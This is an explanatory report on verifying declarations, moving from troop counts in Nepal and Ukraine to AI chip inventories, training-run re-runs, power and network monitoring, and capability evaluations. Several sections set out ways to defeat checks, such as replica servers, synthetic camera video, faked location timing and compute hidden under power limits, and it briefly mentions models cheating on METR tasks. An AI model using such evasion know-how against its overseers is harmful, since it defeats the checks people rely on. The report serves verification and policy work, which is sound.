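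Poland declared 130 soldiers fewer than its limit. Understating the strength of a single army company could have hidden a violation, and inspectors cannot detect an error that small by comparing declared strength with barracks beds. But the small margin is not evidence of cheating, because the figures are for authorised posts, and a ministry that plans its posts to fit a limit will end up just below it. A developer that declares 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP may likewise have planned its training run to stay under the European threshold.

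A checker that can make few visits should therefore compare each country's margin below its limit with the error in the inspection method. If inspections could establish a national total to within 10%, the uncertainty would be about 82,000 for Russia, far less than its margin of 630,000. For Poland the uncertainty would be about 23,000, against a margin of 130, so only a count of individual people could show whether Poland was within its limit.

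### Interviewing every fighter in Nepal

The United Nations attempted such a count in Nepal in 2007. A peace agreement had ended the war between the government and Maoist rebels the year before, and the rebels' army had moved into camps. The UN Mission in Nepal (UNMIN) had to establish who in the camps qualified as a member of that army.

In the first stage, UNMIN recorded brief details of everyone in the seven main camps and their satellites. It photographed each person and gave them an identity card with a bar code, according to UN material republished on the website RAOnline. This was a headcount, and UNMIN had not yet verified what people said about themselves.

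In the second stage, the UN mission interviewed them one by one. Martin, then the UN Secretary-General's representative, explained in his press statement *Nepal* that UN arms monitors led the teams, which included registration staff from the UN Development Programme. In *UN Nepal mission rejects criticism over Maoist verification*, the mission explained that people had to have joined before 25 May 2006, have been born before 25 May 1988 and show a Maoist army identity card. The interviews were confidential, and the teams referred doubtful cases to a higher level.

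UNMIN's figures of 27 December 2007, also on RAOnline, account for everyone.

| Outcome | People |
|---|---|
| Verified as members of the Maoist army | 19,602 |
| Did not appear for an interview | 8,640 |
| Disqualified as too young | 2,973 |
| Disqualified as having joined too late | 1,035 |
| Total registered | 32,250 |

The total includes 932 people who first presented themselves in the second stage. UNMIN accepted 679 of them.

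The first headcount found more than 30,000 people in the camps, which would have satisfied an inspector who only counted heads. Interviews then showed that 39% of those registered did not qualify. Inspectors have to check people individually to establish whether they belong in the total, because a headcount can show only that the declared number of people exist.

The largest group, the 8,640 absentees, is also the hardest to interpret. They may have gone home, or they may have joined the camps only to be registered and then avoided an interview they expected to fail. UNMIN disqualified them without having to decide which explanation was true.

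The interviews also relied on identity cards that the Maoists had issued, so someone with a card and a rehearsed story could pass. The Maoists registered only 3,475 weapons, according to the Peace Accords Matrix's *Verification/Monitoring Mechanism*, a University of Notre Dame database. That is about one for every nine registered people. UNMIN could not disqualify anyone for lacking a weapon, because the government and the Maoists had agreed that a fighter didn't need one to qualify.

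The work was slow. The Himalayan Times' *UNMIN team interviews 550 more PLA soldiers* reported that a team of 120 interviewed 550 people in one day in June 2007. At that rate, 32,250 interviews would take 59 days, and checking Poland's 233,870 soldiers would take 425. The method suits a force that stays in a few camps and has something to gain from the result. A working army would probably not accept it, though interviewers could reduce the work by taking a random sample.

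UNMIN had no power to enforce its findings or discharge anyone. UN News' *Nepal* reported that after the first camp, UNMIN paused the interviews and let military representatives discuss disputed cases, but insisted that any review use only the agreed criteria. According to the Peace Accords Matrix, the 4,008 people UNMIN disqualified after interviews received allowances, and their planned discharge did not take place in 2008 because of political uncertainty.

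### Troop limits in the drafts for Ukraine

Several drafts of a settlement between Russia and Ukraine specify a size for the Ukrainian army, but no method for counting its troops has become public. The American 28-point plan of November 2025 would have limited Ukraine's armed forces to 600,000 personnel. As printed in TRT World's *This is Trump's 28-point plan to end Russia-Ukraine war*, that point is one sentence long and does not define who counts as personnel. Another point would have set up a joint American-Russian working group, without Ukraine, to ensure compliance with the whole agreement.

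Later that month, Ukrainian and American officials raised the figure to 800,000 in peacetime, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Dnevni avaz's *Procurio ključni detalj*. The 20-point draft that President Volodymyr Zelensky described in December kept that figure. *Zelenskyy revealed all 20 points of the peace agreement* explains that the draft also provides for monitoring the line of contact between the two armies from space. Satellites there might detect preparations for an attack, but would provide little evidence of how many soldiers are on the rolls in Kyiv or Lviv. Observador's *Os 20 pontos do plano de paz dos Estados Unidos* (2025) noted that nobody had published the full text, so the draft may contain more on checking than the summary does.

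The current size of Ukraine's army is uncertain. Zelensky called 800,000 the actual number, but according to *In new peace plan, number of Armed Forces personnel is 800,000*, he had given 880,000 in January 2025. The Financial Times put the wartime strength at about 900,000. The army may have shrunk, or the figures may cover different groups. A text modelled on CFE-1A, in which Ukraine once accepted a limit of 450,000, would at least specify which categories of soldier are counted.

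DeCamp (2026) reported in *Ukraine Wants Western Funding for 800,000-Strong Military for 10 Years After War* that in November 2026 Ukraine asked its Western partners to pay for an army of 800,000 for ten years after the war. He added that during talks in 2022 Russia reportedly demanded a limit of 85,000, while Ukraine offered 250,000.

The request changes what a checker should look for, because the same number could now serve as a ceiling, which encourages under-reporting, and as a basis for payment, which encourages over-reporting. A settlement could use these opposing incentives to discourage both by requiring one declaration for both purposes. Ukraine would then lose money for any soldier it left out to satisfy Russia, and move closer to the limit with any it invented for the donors. The declaration would have to count the people actually serving, because authorised posts do not show how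 many wages are due.

None of this is in force. A newer American package covers reconstruction, security guarantees, a ceasefire and energy, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *U.S. and Europe draft new four-point Ukraine peace plan* (2026). Talks in Abu Dhabi in November produced a prisoner release and a promise to keep talking, as Hürriyet Daily News' *Russia-Ukraine agree 'biggest' prisoner release after talks* (2026) reported.

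### How many sites to visit

A checking body can rarely visit everything, so it needs to know how likely a given number of visits is to find a false entry. Suppose a state declares N sites, the figures for F of them are false, and the checker picks n sites at random. If every visit to a false site exposes it, then

chance of finding at least one = 1 − C(N − F, n) ÷ C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the chance that every visit goes to an honest site.

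If 5 of 100 sites are false, 10 visits have a 42% chance of finding at least one of them. The first visit has a 95 in 100 chance of going to an honest site, the second 94 in 99, and so on down to 86 in 91. Multiplying these gives a 58% chance that all 10 visits go to honest sites.

| Visits, out of 100 sites | 1 false site | 5 false sites | 20 false sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 42% | 90% |
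| 30 | 30% | 84% | over 99% |
| 45 | 45% | 95% | over 99% |

A state that wants to hide 5,000 soldiers does better to hide them all at one base than to hide 1,000 at each of five, because the checker is then less likely to visit a base with a false count. But the larger error would be more obvious if the checker did visit that base, and the checker can respond by visiting large bases more often than small ones.

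The percentages depend on conditions that real inspections often fail to meet. The checker has to choose the sites, the host must not learn the choice early enough to prepare, and the visit has to expose the false figure. If an inspector who only compares beds with declared numbers notices half of the false sites he visits, 30 visits have about a 56% chance of finding at least one, instead of 84%. Better access during each visit can therefore improve the chance of detection as much as many more visits would.

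Repetition helps a checker with a small budget. Ten new random visits each year would have about an 80% chance of finding at least one of the same five false sites within three years. If 30 visits find nothing, the checker still can't conclude that all 100 declarations are true, because it would have had a 16% chance of finding nothing even with five false sites. The formula also covers only the sites on the declared list.

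### Counting chips by their serial numbers

AI developers have far fewer sites than armies have bases, and a checker might visit all the large ones. The problem then is the number of chips in each building. When a building holds a very large number, the formula simplifies to

chance of finding at least one missing chip ≈ 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ,

where s is the share of declared chips that are missing and n is the number the inspector looks for.

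About 3,200 H100 chips could reach the European threshold in 90 days, by the earlier calculation. Suppose a developer declared 100,000 chips at a site but had moved 3,200 of them elsewhere. An inspector who looked for 93 chips, picked at random by serial number, would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. This would take far less work than 32,250 interviews.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) gives the most detailed instructions for such a visit. It covers US export controls, which forbid the sale of advanced chips to some countries, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces them. Before the visit, the company sends its export licence, an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks, its shipping records and the names of the staff who will receive the inspectors. On site, the inspectors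 compare a random sample of chips with the inventory and take photographs with time and location data. Their report lists any discrepancies and any explanation the company offers.

The agency's records are a weak basis for comparison because they show how many chips a customer has received over the years, not how many are in the building now. Only some data centres have to keep inventory logs and report them twice a year. Avellar and Grunewald suggest extending that duty to others.

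An export inspector wants to know whether chips have left. Extra chips may matter more to a checker worried about undeclared training, and a sample drawn from the declared list can't reveal them. The checker also has to choose racks at random, read the numbers on the chips and look for them in the inventory. SIGAR used this method when it looked up the Afghan soldiers it had met.

Electricity use can reveal the extra chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes comparing the power a data centre draws with the power its declared chips should need. At 1.2 kW each, 10,000 declared chips need 12 MW. If the meter shows 16 MW, the unexplained 4 MW is enough for another 3,300 chips. At a site of several hundred megawatts, the same 4 MW could fall within ordinary variation.

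### Dummy servers in a warehouse

A serial number reliably identifies a chip only if it is securely attached to it. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three men with diverting servers with restricted AI chips to China. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, claimed to be their final user, and sent many of them on to China.

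The manufacturer's compliance staff wanted to see the servers. The indictment alleges that the defendants filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas and presented some of them for the manufacturer's audit in August 2025. They later prepared some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department inspection, using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers. The warehouse's surveillance cameras recorded the work. Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

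One of the three, a contractor, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The charges against the other two remain allegations.

The case shows that a visit can be worse than none if inspectors only read stickers, because it produces an official record that the chips are present. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether the equipment runs, look for damaged labels and check visitors' credentials against the names sent in advance. A stronger method is to switch on a chip and verify its identity using a secret cryptographic key built into it, which a replica would lack. This takes more time, so they suggest using serial numbers to screen many chips and the key to confirm a few.

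### Cameras, seals and distant checks

Between visits, a checker can leave equipment behind or query the chips remotely. Avellar and Grunewald selected methods that they think the United States could introduce within about a year and rated each for maturity and effectiveness.

| Check | Maturity | Effectiveness | A way to defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit in person | Established | High | Replicas with real labels |
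| Fixed cameras | Relatively established | Medium | Synthetic video |
| Video tour by the host's staff, directed by the auditor | Relatively established | Medium | Staged rooms or synthetic video |
| Return of chips picked at random | Novel | High | Swapped serial numbers |
| Location from response time | Novel | High | Faster private lines |

"Novel" means that the technology exists but nobody yet uses the method for export control. A "high" rating for a novel method is an expectation, whereas inspectors have decades of experience with visits and cameras.

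The IAEA monitors nuclear material without an inspector in the room by using cameras in containers that reveal tampering. UN inspectors in Iraq used remote-controlled cameras at missile engine test stands. A host might now replace the real footage with AI-generated video. Avellar and Grunewald propose placing each camera in view of another and storing a cryptographic certificate in it to prove where the footage comes from. On a live tour, the auditor can ask staff to hold up a code or open a particular rack. Avellar and Grunewald also mention a nuclear system in which lasers register movement around guarded items, so that a cheat would have to fool two kinds of sensor at once.

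Inspectors would not have to recount a rack if they had closed it with a seal that nobody can remove without leaving a trace. Repairs make this difficult because each one would break a seal. In a study of 1,056 GPUs that Avellar and Grunewald cite, technicians replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, a data centre with 100,000 chips would need about 450 replacements a year, more than one a day. The host would have to log every repair and keep the failed chips until the next visit.

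The same repair work makes it practical for owners to hand in chips for inspection. The agency would pick serial numbers from a central register, and the owner would have to deliver those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office within, for example, 24 to 48 hours. The deadline is meant to be too short to bring a chip back from another country. Staff at the office would check that each chip is genuine and send it back. An independent checking body could use its own offices, but it would still need the register, which does not exist yet.

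Response time can show that a chip is close to a known place. A server at a known location sends the chip a message that only its secret key can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so

greatest possible distance ≈ 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2.

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip after 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away and cannot be in China. A slow reply proves much less, because the operator can delay it or the network may be busy.

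Ordinary internet traffic takes detours, so a practical system has to allow replies some extra time. An operator with a fast private line can use that allowance to make a distant chip seem closer, and one who takes over the server can fake the measurement. The method also cannot locate a chip that is in a crate or switched off. But it is cheap, with Avellar and Grunewald citing estimates of under $1 million to develop the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. A rudimentary version exists for the H100, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own. The Chip Security Act, a bill that would require some form of location check on exported chips, passed a committee of the US House of Representatives in March 2026.

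For a compute inventory, this means the checker can test every day whether each registered chip responds. Unregistered chips would not respond, so the checker would still have to search the data centre in person to find them.

### Borrowed soldiers and resold chips

If inspectors visit ten bases on successive days, the host can drive the same 1,000 soldiers from one to the next. Each count will be correct, but the inspectors will have counted the same people ten times. They could prevent this by sending ten teams on the same morning, or by marking people as they count them, which UNMIN's photographs and bar codes made possible. The police unit in Herat fell short even with advance notice, but a better-organised commander might have borrowed people to fill the gap.

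Moving a large cluster takes much longer than moving a battalion, and the chips can't be used in transit. A day's notice is therefore less risky for a data centre inspection than for a base inspection. Several weeks' notice is riskier, because a host could collect replicas or rent another company's chips.

Inspectors can also interview soldiers privately, and may learn, for example, that half of them arrived the day before. UNMIN found nearly 3,000 people who were too young partly by asking. An inspector can verify a chip's identity more reliably than that of most recruits, but can't learn from the chip who owned it a week earlier.

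A single count of chips goes out of date if the owner sells 5,000 of them the day after the inspectors leave. Baker and colleagues propose tracking random samples of chips from the factory until they are destroyed, checking their location and owner along the way. Chips already in use were not tracked from the factory, but the researchers think it may be possible to trace many of them afterwards. Under the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the count would start from chip makers' and distributors' sales records for the previous few years, and people would visit suspected sites to confirm what is there.

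A checker could use sales records and visits to compile a fairly reliable inventory of large data centres, probably better than any government had of its neighbours' soldiers. Even a complete inventory would not show what the chips were used for.

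## Checking what the declared chips were used for

A hall of registered chips might be training a model, answering users' requests or forecasting the weather, and only the developer's own logs record which. Here too, the checker has to test correctness and completeness separately, confirming that the declared work took place as described and that the known chips did no other work. The checker can re-run samples of the declared work to test the description, and measure power and network traffic to help find undeclared work.

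### Fixing the records before the draw

Training changes a model's parameters, or weights, in many small steps, each based on a batch of data. Anyone who has the weights from one point in training, the next batches and the software can repeat those steps and check whether they get the same result. Repeating a whole run would take as much computation as the original, so a checker repeats a random sample of the steps.

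The sample is worthless if the developer can alter the records after learning which ones the checker wants. The developer can rule this out by sending the checker a cryptographic hash of each file beforehand. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and it changes completely if anybody alters the file. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash, so sending the hash commits the developer to the file without revealing it.

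One hash can cover many files. In a Merkle tree, the developer hashes each file, then hashes the hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one hash, the "root", remains. With about a million files, twenty intermediate hashes are enough to prove later that a particular file was among them.

*SciCheck* (2026), a scheme for checking training runs that scientists report, combines these tools:

1. The scientist divides the run into segments, each with the same number of training steps.
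2. For every segment, the scientist saves the starting weights, the other settings needed to resume training, a list of the batches and the final weights.
3. After each pass through the data, the scientist hashes these records into a Merkle tree and puts the root on a public ledger.
4. The verifier draws segments using a random number that did not exist when the scientist committed, such as the hash of the ledger's next entry.
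5. The verifier restores the starting weights, repeats the steps and compares the result with the final weights in the records.

The same procedure would work between an AI developer and a checking body, if they could agree on a machine for the last step.

### What 45 re-runs can show

Suppose a developer divides a run into 10,000 segments and 500 of them, or 5%, are false. It may have trained on data it did not list, or never have done the calculation at all. Each re-run has a 95% chance of landing on an honest segment, so by the same reasoning as for site visits,

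chance of finding at least one false segment ≈ 1 − 0.95⁴⁵ ≈ 90%.

The 45 re-runs need 0.45% of the original computing. If the run took 10²⁵ FLOP, 64 H100 chips at 40% utilisation would finish them in about 20 days. If only 1% of the segments are false, 45 re-runs have a 36% chance of finding one, and the checker needs about 300 for a 95% chance.

Shorter segments reduce the compute needed for each re-run, but the developer has to store more sets of weights. One set for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B takes 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Ten thousand sets would take 8.1 petabytes, not counting the other settings.

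The 90% figure assumes that the developer fixed the records before the draw. As with site visits, it also assumes that the developer could not predict or influence the choice, and that re-running a false segment always exposes it. A developer could also design code and data to pass a partial re-run, and Baker and colleagues list detecting this as an open problem.

A developer that wants to understate its compute would leave work out of the records rather than falsify segments. But each segment has to start from the weights the previous one ended with, so a missing stretch would leave a jump in the weights. The checker should also examine both ends of the chain. An untrained model should predict text about as badly as guessing, so if the starting weights do better, they have already been trained. The final weights should match the developer's released model.

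These tests would link a released model to a declared amount of training, but they would not reveal a second model that the developer trained on the same chips and did not declare.

### Getting the same answer twice

Two honest runs of the same segment usually give slightly different weights. Chips round their results, so the order of additions can change the total. If a machine keeps three digits and adds 0.4 to 100 twice, it gets 100 each time, because it rounds 100.4 down. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. An AI chip splits each large sum among many small processors, and the order in which they finish can vary.

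*SciCheck* deals with this by allowing a small difference, measured relative to how far the weights moved during the segment. A larger allowance fails fewer honest developers but leaves more room for tampering.

The alternative is to make the chips add in a fixed order. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang measured how much this slows training on a model with 7 billion parameters and eight H100 chips. The slowdown was 1.6% with passages of 2,048 tokens and 8.2% with passages of 8,192. The measurements cover one common way of dividing a model among chips. Another method, which large developers often use inside each server, lost at least 64% of its communication speed in the settings that gave repeatable results. The researchers propose new software to avoid this.

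Even with a fixed order, a re-run can differ from an honest record, because hardware sometimes produces a wrong number without warning. From published failure rates, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect between 100 and 1,000 such errors in a run of ten million chip-hours. A single error looks the same as tampering, so a checker would have to repeat a failed test, and perhaps test the neighbouring segments, before accusing anyone.

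### Looking for other work in the power supply

Inspectors can compare a data centre's power use with its declared chips, and they could also compare it with the declared work. They would estimate how much energy that work should have needed, by re-running samples of it if possible, and ask about any excess.

A power reading is weak evidence of the total number of operations, because the energy per operation varies and the meter shows only the sum. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated the largest amount of hidden work that a power reading cannot rule out, as a share of what the machine could do at full speed. On Nvidia's older A100 chips, the worst case was 116%. The share can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. The hardware may not be able to reach this upper limit, but one schedule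 they tested hid at least 41%.

The limit fell to 5.9% under the tightest restrictions they considered, including the right to re-run the declared work. They assumed that the meter was perfect and that the declared work really ran, which someone else would have to establish.

If the same 5.9% share applied to a cluster of 100,000 H100s, up to about 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of work could go undetected in 90 days, more than four times the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The method would rule out a hidden 90-day run of 10²⁵ FLOP only in a cluster of fewer than about 22,000 chips.

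Power readings are better at showing what kind of work a chip does. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), researchers put a coil around a GPU's supply cable and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip was idle, training or answering requests. They taught a program to recognize the permitted work (idling and answering requests) and flag everything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. When the researchers alternated hidden training with permitted work, the program detected all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds.

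The program also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If each of 100,000 chips had its own monitor with the same error rate, the checker would receive about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so it would have to look for alarms from many chips at once.

A more serious weakness of the method is the sample recording of permitted work. If the operator trains a model while the checker makes that recording, the program learns to treat training as normal. It may then miss hidden training while raising no alarm on the declared work, so the checker would have no warning. Someone has to supervise the recording or re-run the work that the operator claims to have done during it.

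*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models a single meter for the whole building, which would be cheaper than thousands of coils. Training repeats the same cycle, about once a second in the paper's illustration, which gives the building's power draw a rhythm that answering requests lacks. But power supplies and energy storage between the chips and the meter can smooth away this rhythm while leaving the rest of the signal intact. The meter should therefore be as close to the chips as the operator will allow.

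### Counting exchanges between servers

Chips that train a model together have to exchange results, normally after every step. A checker could count these exchanges using network taps, devices that copy the traffic on a cable. If the developer declares 500,000 training steps and the checker counts 800,000 exchanges of the kind that ends a step, the developer has to explain the extra 300,000. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that this only requires comparing two whole numbers. The amount of traffic also grows with the number of layers in the model, which gives the checker a rough test of the model's declared size.

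The taps have to cover every cable between the servers, and they do not capture what chips inside one server send to each other. They also reveal little about training in which servers rarely communicate. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* raises the related objection that limits on communication between servers may constrain reinforcement learning less than other training. Its author at first doubted that anyone could introduce strong enough measures at short notice, but later added that this was probably feasible.

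### Six layers of evidence

Because each method has gaps, Baker and colleagues propose combining six layers. Any one layer, if fully implemented, could in principle be enough to verify an agreement. The proposal is meant for projects that use thousands of chips for months.

| Layer | What it would do | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Record the chip's activity for confidential analysis | Some versions are common, but not ones that rival states could trust |
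| Network taps | Compare traffic between chips with the declared work | Taps exist; the analysis needs development |
| Power meters and other sensors, with re-runs | Check that the declared work adds up to the expected total | Methods under study |
| Whistleblower programmes | Encourage staff to report violations | Precedents; effectiveness unclear |
| Interviews with staff | Look for inconsistent accounts | Precedents; effectiveness unclear |
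| National intelligence | Collect evidence without consent | In use; hard for others to verify |

The technical layers differ mainly in when they could be ready and what equipment they would replace. Chip features might eventually give the smallest margin of error, but the checker would have to trust the manufacturer, and owners might have to replace insecure chips. Some taps and sensors could go into existing data centres, though the strongest taps need redesigned equipment next to the chips.

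Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified, but only in theory. They expect that a determined state could get around the three technical layers until substantial research has been done. Their study is a working paper based on published work and 18 expert interviews, and it has not been formally peer reviewed.

They call the layers "largely independent", which seems too generous for the taps and sensors. Both would send their data to a small group of trusted computers for analysis, so a flaw in those computers could defeat two layers at once. The staff layers don't have that weakness, and they are the ones a checker could start with now.

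### A design for parties that trust nobody's chips

Re-running a developer's work requires access to its model, data and code, which are its most valuable secrets. The developer won't put them on a rival government's computer, and the rival government won't trust a result from the developer's own. In a 2026 working paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya tries to solve this problem without a chip that both sides trust. The paper is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI.

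1. Network taps hash all the traffic that enters or leaves a group of servers. They don't interpret it.
2. The hashes leave through an optical fibre that splits, so that both sides receive them. The developer recalculates them to confirm that the taps sent out nothing else.
3. The developer keeps the traffic itself, or the means to reproduce it, with a list of what each stretch contained.
4. Later, the checker picks hashes at random.
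5. The developer feeds the matching data into a sealed room in its own data centre, with no connection to the outside.
6. At least three sets of computers in the room repeat the work separately. The developer trusts one, the checker another and a third party the last.
7. If they agree, a minimal result leaves the room, such as the hashes and the word that there was no problem.

If the developer can't produce data that match a hash, it fails the test. If the computers' results differ, nothing leaves and both sides investigate.

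Nobody has to trust the fast chips that do the re-running. A small, simple computer gives them the inputs but withholds the answer the developer claimed, so a rigged chip can't copy it.

Some parts of the system already exist. Stock exchanges tap and time-stamp their network traffic, and the one in Frankfurt used 60 devices to do this. Cankaya has shown, with a 4-billion-parameter model, that software can reproduce a chip's rounding exactly if the developer records details such as the chip type and how many requests the chip handled together. But nobody has built the whole system, and the paper lists unsolved problems, including how to install and power the taps securely. The target cost is less than 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%.

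The design also suits answering requests better than training. A group of a few hundred chips can answer requests on its own, and only text and files need to cross its boundary. For training, the boundary might have to enclose the whole cluster, or the taps would have to handle far heavier traffic inside it.

Cankaya argues that imperfect security can deter a party that wants to keep its cheating secret, because one failed test is enough to expose it. Deterrence holds if the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught exceeds the gain from cheating. Better equipment raises the chance of detection, but the loss depends on how other governments, customers and courts respond.

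### Proving a calculation without showing it

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need for the sealed room. This mathematical method lets one party convince another that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. For example, a developer could prove that the model behind a published hash produced a particular answer without disclosing the model's weights.

Researchers have built such proofs for models that answer requests, but they are slow. One system needed 803 seconds on one A100 to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. Even at that speed, proofs are useful for checking a random sample of requests. Cankaya calculates from that speed that in a fleet of 200,000 chips, 100 chips set aside for proofs could test about 11,000 requests a day. If every proof succeeded, the checker could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the requests broke the rules.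 Nobody has run such an audit.

Training is harder to prove, because it involves correcting the weights as well as making predictions. Existing systems also convert the model to arithmetic without rounding, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one the chips did. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report an earlier estimate that proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. They believe a different design could bring the extra cost to the developer below 10 per cent.

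In their protocol, the developer publishes hashes of the model's design, dataset and starting weights before training. The checker then picks some of the data at random, and the developer proves that it ran one complete training step on that data. During the rest of the run, the chips hash six intermediate results in every layer at every step, while an external tap hashes the traffic between servers.

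The checker can challenge any step. The developer repeats it from the saved weights, and a program checks random entries of the result and produces a short proof. If the program checks 4,605 entries, the chance of missing an error that affects 1% of the result's entries is about 1 in 10²⁰. The developer can also commit in advance to a ceiling on total FLOP, such as a regulator's compute threshold. Each proof then includes a running total, and no valid proof is possible once the total passes the ceiling.

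Most of this is still a plan. In a test on only eight chips, fixing the order of additions caused a slowdown of 1.6% to 8.2%. For a $100 million training run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, the researchers estimate that the developer would pay a total of $2 million to $10 million. A typical set of challenges would add about $326,000. Proving one full training step would take about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs.

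The word "possible" in the paper's title is their forecast. They expect a working demonstration in about 36 months if research solves 13 open problems. The riskiest is producing a zero-knowledge proof of the correction stage of training in the chips' own arithmetic, which nobody has yet done even for a model with a million parameters. If that proves impossible, they will have to redesign the protocol.

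The protocol also does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training spread over several data centres. These are large exceptions, since DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model and reinforcement learning is a growing part of what developers do.

This broadly agrees with more cautious studies from 2025. Erben and colleagues found that some verification methods still needed new technology. Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing, but could after five years of serious effort. The 2026 papers make that forecast more credible by supplying designs and some measurements, but they don't give a regulator anything it could install this year to confirm a declared training total.

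### Consent before the run

All the technical methods require the developer's early cooperation. The developer has to save its weights on a schedule, slow its chips slightly so that others can repeat the work, and let outsiders install taps, coils or a sealed room. A checker that first becomes suspicious after the run can still ask for the saved weights, but if the developer never committed to them, the developer has had months to prepare a convincing fake set.

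A law or treaty can make installing the equipment a condition of operating a large data centre. The developer can still refuse and accept the penalty, or agree to it in one building and train in another. Once the equipment is running, the developer can't easily withdraw in secret, because the hashes would stop arriving and the checker would notice the same day.

Before any of the equipment exists, developers could send a checking body the hash of each saved set of weights on the day they save it. This would take little effort and reveal nothing about the model. The checker could not do much with the hashes at first, but if trusted machines for re-running the work became available two years later, it could test the old records, which the developer would have had no chance to rewrite.

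## Testing declared AI capabilities

Training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, so developers also declare capabilities directly. A developer may declare that its model can find flaws in software, or that it cannot do AI research without people. A checking body can test such a declaration by giving the model tasks.

Capability scores are less stable than troop counts. Two evaluators who test the same model on the same morning may get quite different scores, because a score depends on the instructions, the tools the model can use, the time it has and how often it may try again. A test shows what the model did under one set-up, whereas the declaration usually concerns the most it can do. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, says it is very difficult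 to make sure that results mean much outside the test settings.

### The version, its safeguards and the days allowed

In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR sent the model tasks and received its answers through an API, a connection that lets one program use another over the internet. METR did not receive a copy of the model.

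OpenAI chose which versions METR could reach this way. It supplied the final checkpoint (the weights at the end of training) and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards. Developers save many checkpoints and may keep adjusting a model after the tests. An evaluator who sees only answers can't confirm that they come from the version the developer later sells, but can repeat some of the tasks on the public product. If the scores differ widely, the evaluator should ask why, though different safeguards may be the reason.

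Safeguards lower some test scores by design. A model that refuses to write attack code fails a hacking task even if it is able to do it. Testing the model with its safeguards shows what an ordinary customer can get from it. To measure the underlying ability, the evaluator needs a version without them, which only the developer can provide. That ability matters if someone steals the weights or finds a way round the refusals.

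The developer also decides how long the test lasts. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate the Astra model before its release. It narrowed its assessment and got only four days. According to NPR, AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which also studies model capabilities, said outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

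A short test is likely to miss abilities that take work to bring out. This helps a developer that wants to declare its model less capable than it is, although tests are probably rushed more often to meet a launch date. No law requires outside evaluation, NPR reports, and the EU's AI Act only recommends it for large developers. An evaluator who thinks four days is too short can refuse the work, or accept it and disclose the conditions, as SecureBio did.

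### Bringing out the best performance

Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's best performance. Much of it concerns the harness, the software that passes a model's commands to a computer and returns the results. With a poor harness, a capable model may lose track of its work or never find the tool it needs.

METR has a standard harness, which makes its results for different models easier to compare. OpenAI also sent METR a guide to setting up Codex, OpenAI's own harness for programming. A model may do better with the harness its developer built for it than with a standard one, so a checker trying to find the most a model can do should try both.

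The evaluator also has to decide how much compute to spend on each answer. If the developer caps the number of requests, or the evaluator runs out of money, the score depends on that limit as well as on the model.

OpenAI gave METR access to the raw chain of thought, the text a model produces while it works through a task. An evaluator can often use this text to see whether the model failed because it lacked the skill, misread the instructions or declined to try. Developers may show outsiders only a summary of this text, which makes failures harder to diagnose.

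The developer has usually had months to learn how to get good results from its model. A checker could therefore ask for the developer's own best score on the same kind of task, along with the set-up that produced it. If the developer got 70% and the checker got 40%, the checker has probably tested the model badly. This comparison helps only if the developer reveals its best score, which it may not do if a high score would trigger new duties.

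### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR designs and scores its own tasks, so the developer has less direct control over scoring than over any other stage. The result for GPT-5.6 Sol was still extremely uncertain because METR had to decide how to count cheating.

METR expresses ability at software tasks as a 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. METR tries the model on tasks of many lengths and fits a curve to its successes and failures. In simplified form,

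odds of success = (time horizon ÷ task length)ᵇ,

where the odds are the number of successes for each failure, and b describes how quickly performance falls as tasks get longer. When the task is as long as the time horizon, the odds are 1, or one success for each failure.

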